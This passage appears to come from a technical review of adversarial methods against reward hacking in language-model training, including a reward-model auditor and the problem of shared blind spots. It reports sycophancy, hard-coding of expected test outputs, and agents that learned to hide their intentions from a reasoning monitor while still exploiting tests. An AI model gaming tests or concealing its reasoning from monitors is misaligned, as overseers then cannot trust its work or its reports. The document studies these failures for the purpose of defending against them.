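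The best version usually gave one score for the whole solution. When the critic scored every token instead, the same Qwen model's accuracy on the mathematics problems fell to 38.4 per cent, far below supervised training. Fanconi and colleagues describe runs in which the learned reward kept rising without a lasting gain in accuracy, which they attribute to the critic's errors in scoring individual tokens. These runs already used a co-trained critic, a buffer of past samples, clipped rewards and a KL penalty. The critic could still rank finished answers. When it picked the best of 16 from that poorly trained policy, accuracy rose from 38.4 to 55.7 per cent.

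### Auditors for a reward model

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses adversarial training to find a reward model's faults before the real policy does. The method has two stages, and the reward model stays frozen in both.

1. One language model, the hacker, trains to get high rewards while avoiding detection. A classifier, the auditor, reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability A that an answer is genuine. Its positive examples are answers that people preferred, and its negative examples are suspicious answers from the hacker.
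2. The auditor is then frozen too, and a new policy trains on the reward multiplied by A^γ, with γ set to 2 or 3. A KL penalty applies as well.

In a test where the reward model scored genuine answers and exploits about equally, the auditor gave genuine answers an average rating of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. With γ = 2, an answer rated 0.89 keeps 79 per cent of its reward, and one rated 0.21 keeps 4 per cent.

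The next table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means passing visible code tests by a trick such as hard-coding the expected output.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Reward only | Reward with KL | Reward with auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (%) | 34.1 | 67.6 | 53.8 | 36.4 |
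| Helpfulness | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.1 | 78.6 |
| Average answer length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 261 | 157 |
| Overlap with reference summaries | 22.8 | 24.1 | 23.5 | 25.0 |
| Gaming of code tests (%) | 3.8 | 56.9 | 43.7 | 18.4 |
| Hidden code tests passed (%) | 31.6 | 37.1 | 34.8 | 38.4 |

The KL penalty reduced all three exploits but also lost some of the useful improvement. The auditor reduced the exploits much further and lost almost none of it. Beigi and colleagues argue that this is because KL acts on the whole distribution, whereas the auditor suppresses only the answers that have gone wrong. That is plausible, but the auditor also had the advantage of learning from preferred answers that the researchers had checked against the true measures for each task, and from a hacker that had already searched for exploits. The paper reports a single KL setting for each model and task, so a better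 β might have narrowed the gap.

In a stricter comparison, Beigi and colleagues retrained the new policy's reward model on the hacker's answers and left out the auditor. Sycophancy was then 43.1 per cent and gaming 32.3 per cent. The hacker's examples therefore account for a good part of the improvement over KL, and the auditor for the rest.

An auditor also works best against the exploits it was trained on. Training on code gaming alone raised a hacker's sycophancy rate from 36.2 to 58.7 per cent, so exploits can spread from one task to another. Protection spread less evenly. An auditor trained on sycophancy cut average answer length from 347 to 178 tokens but lowered code gaming only from 61.3 to 48.2 per cent. A KL penalty alone lowered gaming to 47.9 per cent on what appears to be the same model. For a kind of exploit it was not trained on, the auditor may therefore have added nothing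 to the KL penalty it was used with.

Freezing the auditor in the second stage carries the risks described earlier for frozen discriminators. Beigi and colleagues argue that the auditor can withstand an ordinary policy because it trained against a hacker that was trying to evade it. They report that it misses 5 to 9 per cent of exploits, which may be optimistic. In a separate test, the auditor rated a random genuine answer above a random exploit only 82 per cent of the time on average. The reported error rates imply at least 85 per cent, so the two figures can't come from the same set of answers. Code gaming also remained well above its starting level of 3.8 per cent, as one would expect if the policy drifted toward exploits that the auditor misses.

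### When both sides settle on the same error

Wang and colleagues object that a policy and an evaluator trained together often converge on "shared blind spots." Each improvement in the evaluator changes the policy's training target, and the policy may respond by hiding the fault. They cite an experiment in which a monitor read coding agents' written reasoning. Once the monitor's verdict became part of the training signal, the agents learned to leave their intentions out of the reasoning while continuing to exploit the tests. They also cite work in which repeatedly updating a reward model reduced overoptimization only with some update methods.

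How far this objection applies depends on where the evaluator's labels come from. An ordinary discriminator's labels are always correct, so further training should teach it to detect any unnatural pattern the policy settles into, as long as its inputs show the pattern and its network is large enough to learn it. The chord discriminator's inputs don't include the melody, so it cannot penalize natural chords in the wrong place. If the coherence models also failed to detect this fault, further training would not correct it. The rule for pausing updates can also let any shared error that earns less than 1 on average last for the rest of the run.

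The critic for reasoning has less reliable labels because a solution that reaches the expert's answer through invalid steps counts as positive. If the policy learns to produce such solutions, the critic receives more and more of them as examples of good reasoning, and further training strengthens the error.

The auditor has a similar weakness. To choose negative examples, Beigi and colleagues score each of the hacker's answers by

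S = (1 − C) G

where G is how far its reward exceeds that of the preferred answer. C measures whether the answer differs from the rejected one in the same direction, within the reward model's activations, as the preferred answer does. An exploit that the reward model represents just like a real improvement has a C of 1 and an S of 0, so the auditor never learns to reject it. The paper acknowledges that failures of this kind, and faults in the preference data itself, need other remedies. Dropping C and relying on G alone lowered the auditor's accuracy only a little, from 0.82 to 0.78 on the ranking measure above. But G treats any answer that outscores the preferred one as suspect, including answers that really are better.

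A KL penalty uses a fixed reference model that never learns from the policy, so the reference can't drift with the policy into a shared error. This is a reason to keep the penalty even when a discriminator is the main restraint on the policy, as the accompaniment, reasoning and auditing methods all do.

In related work on robots, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* that a co-trained discriminator's reward can extrapolate poorly when the policy moves far from the demonstrations. They therefore subtract from that reward β times the squared distance between the robot's action and the one a teacher model suggests in the same state, which works much like the KL penalty on a diffusion model's steps. They report that the two terms together performed better than either alone. However, the teacher isn't an independent check on the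 discriminator, because the two share weights and could therefore share mistakes, and the teacher keeps training alongside the policy.
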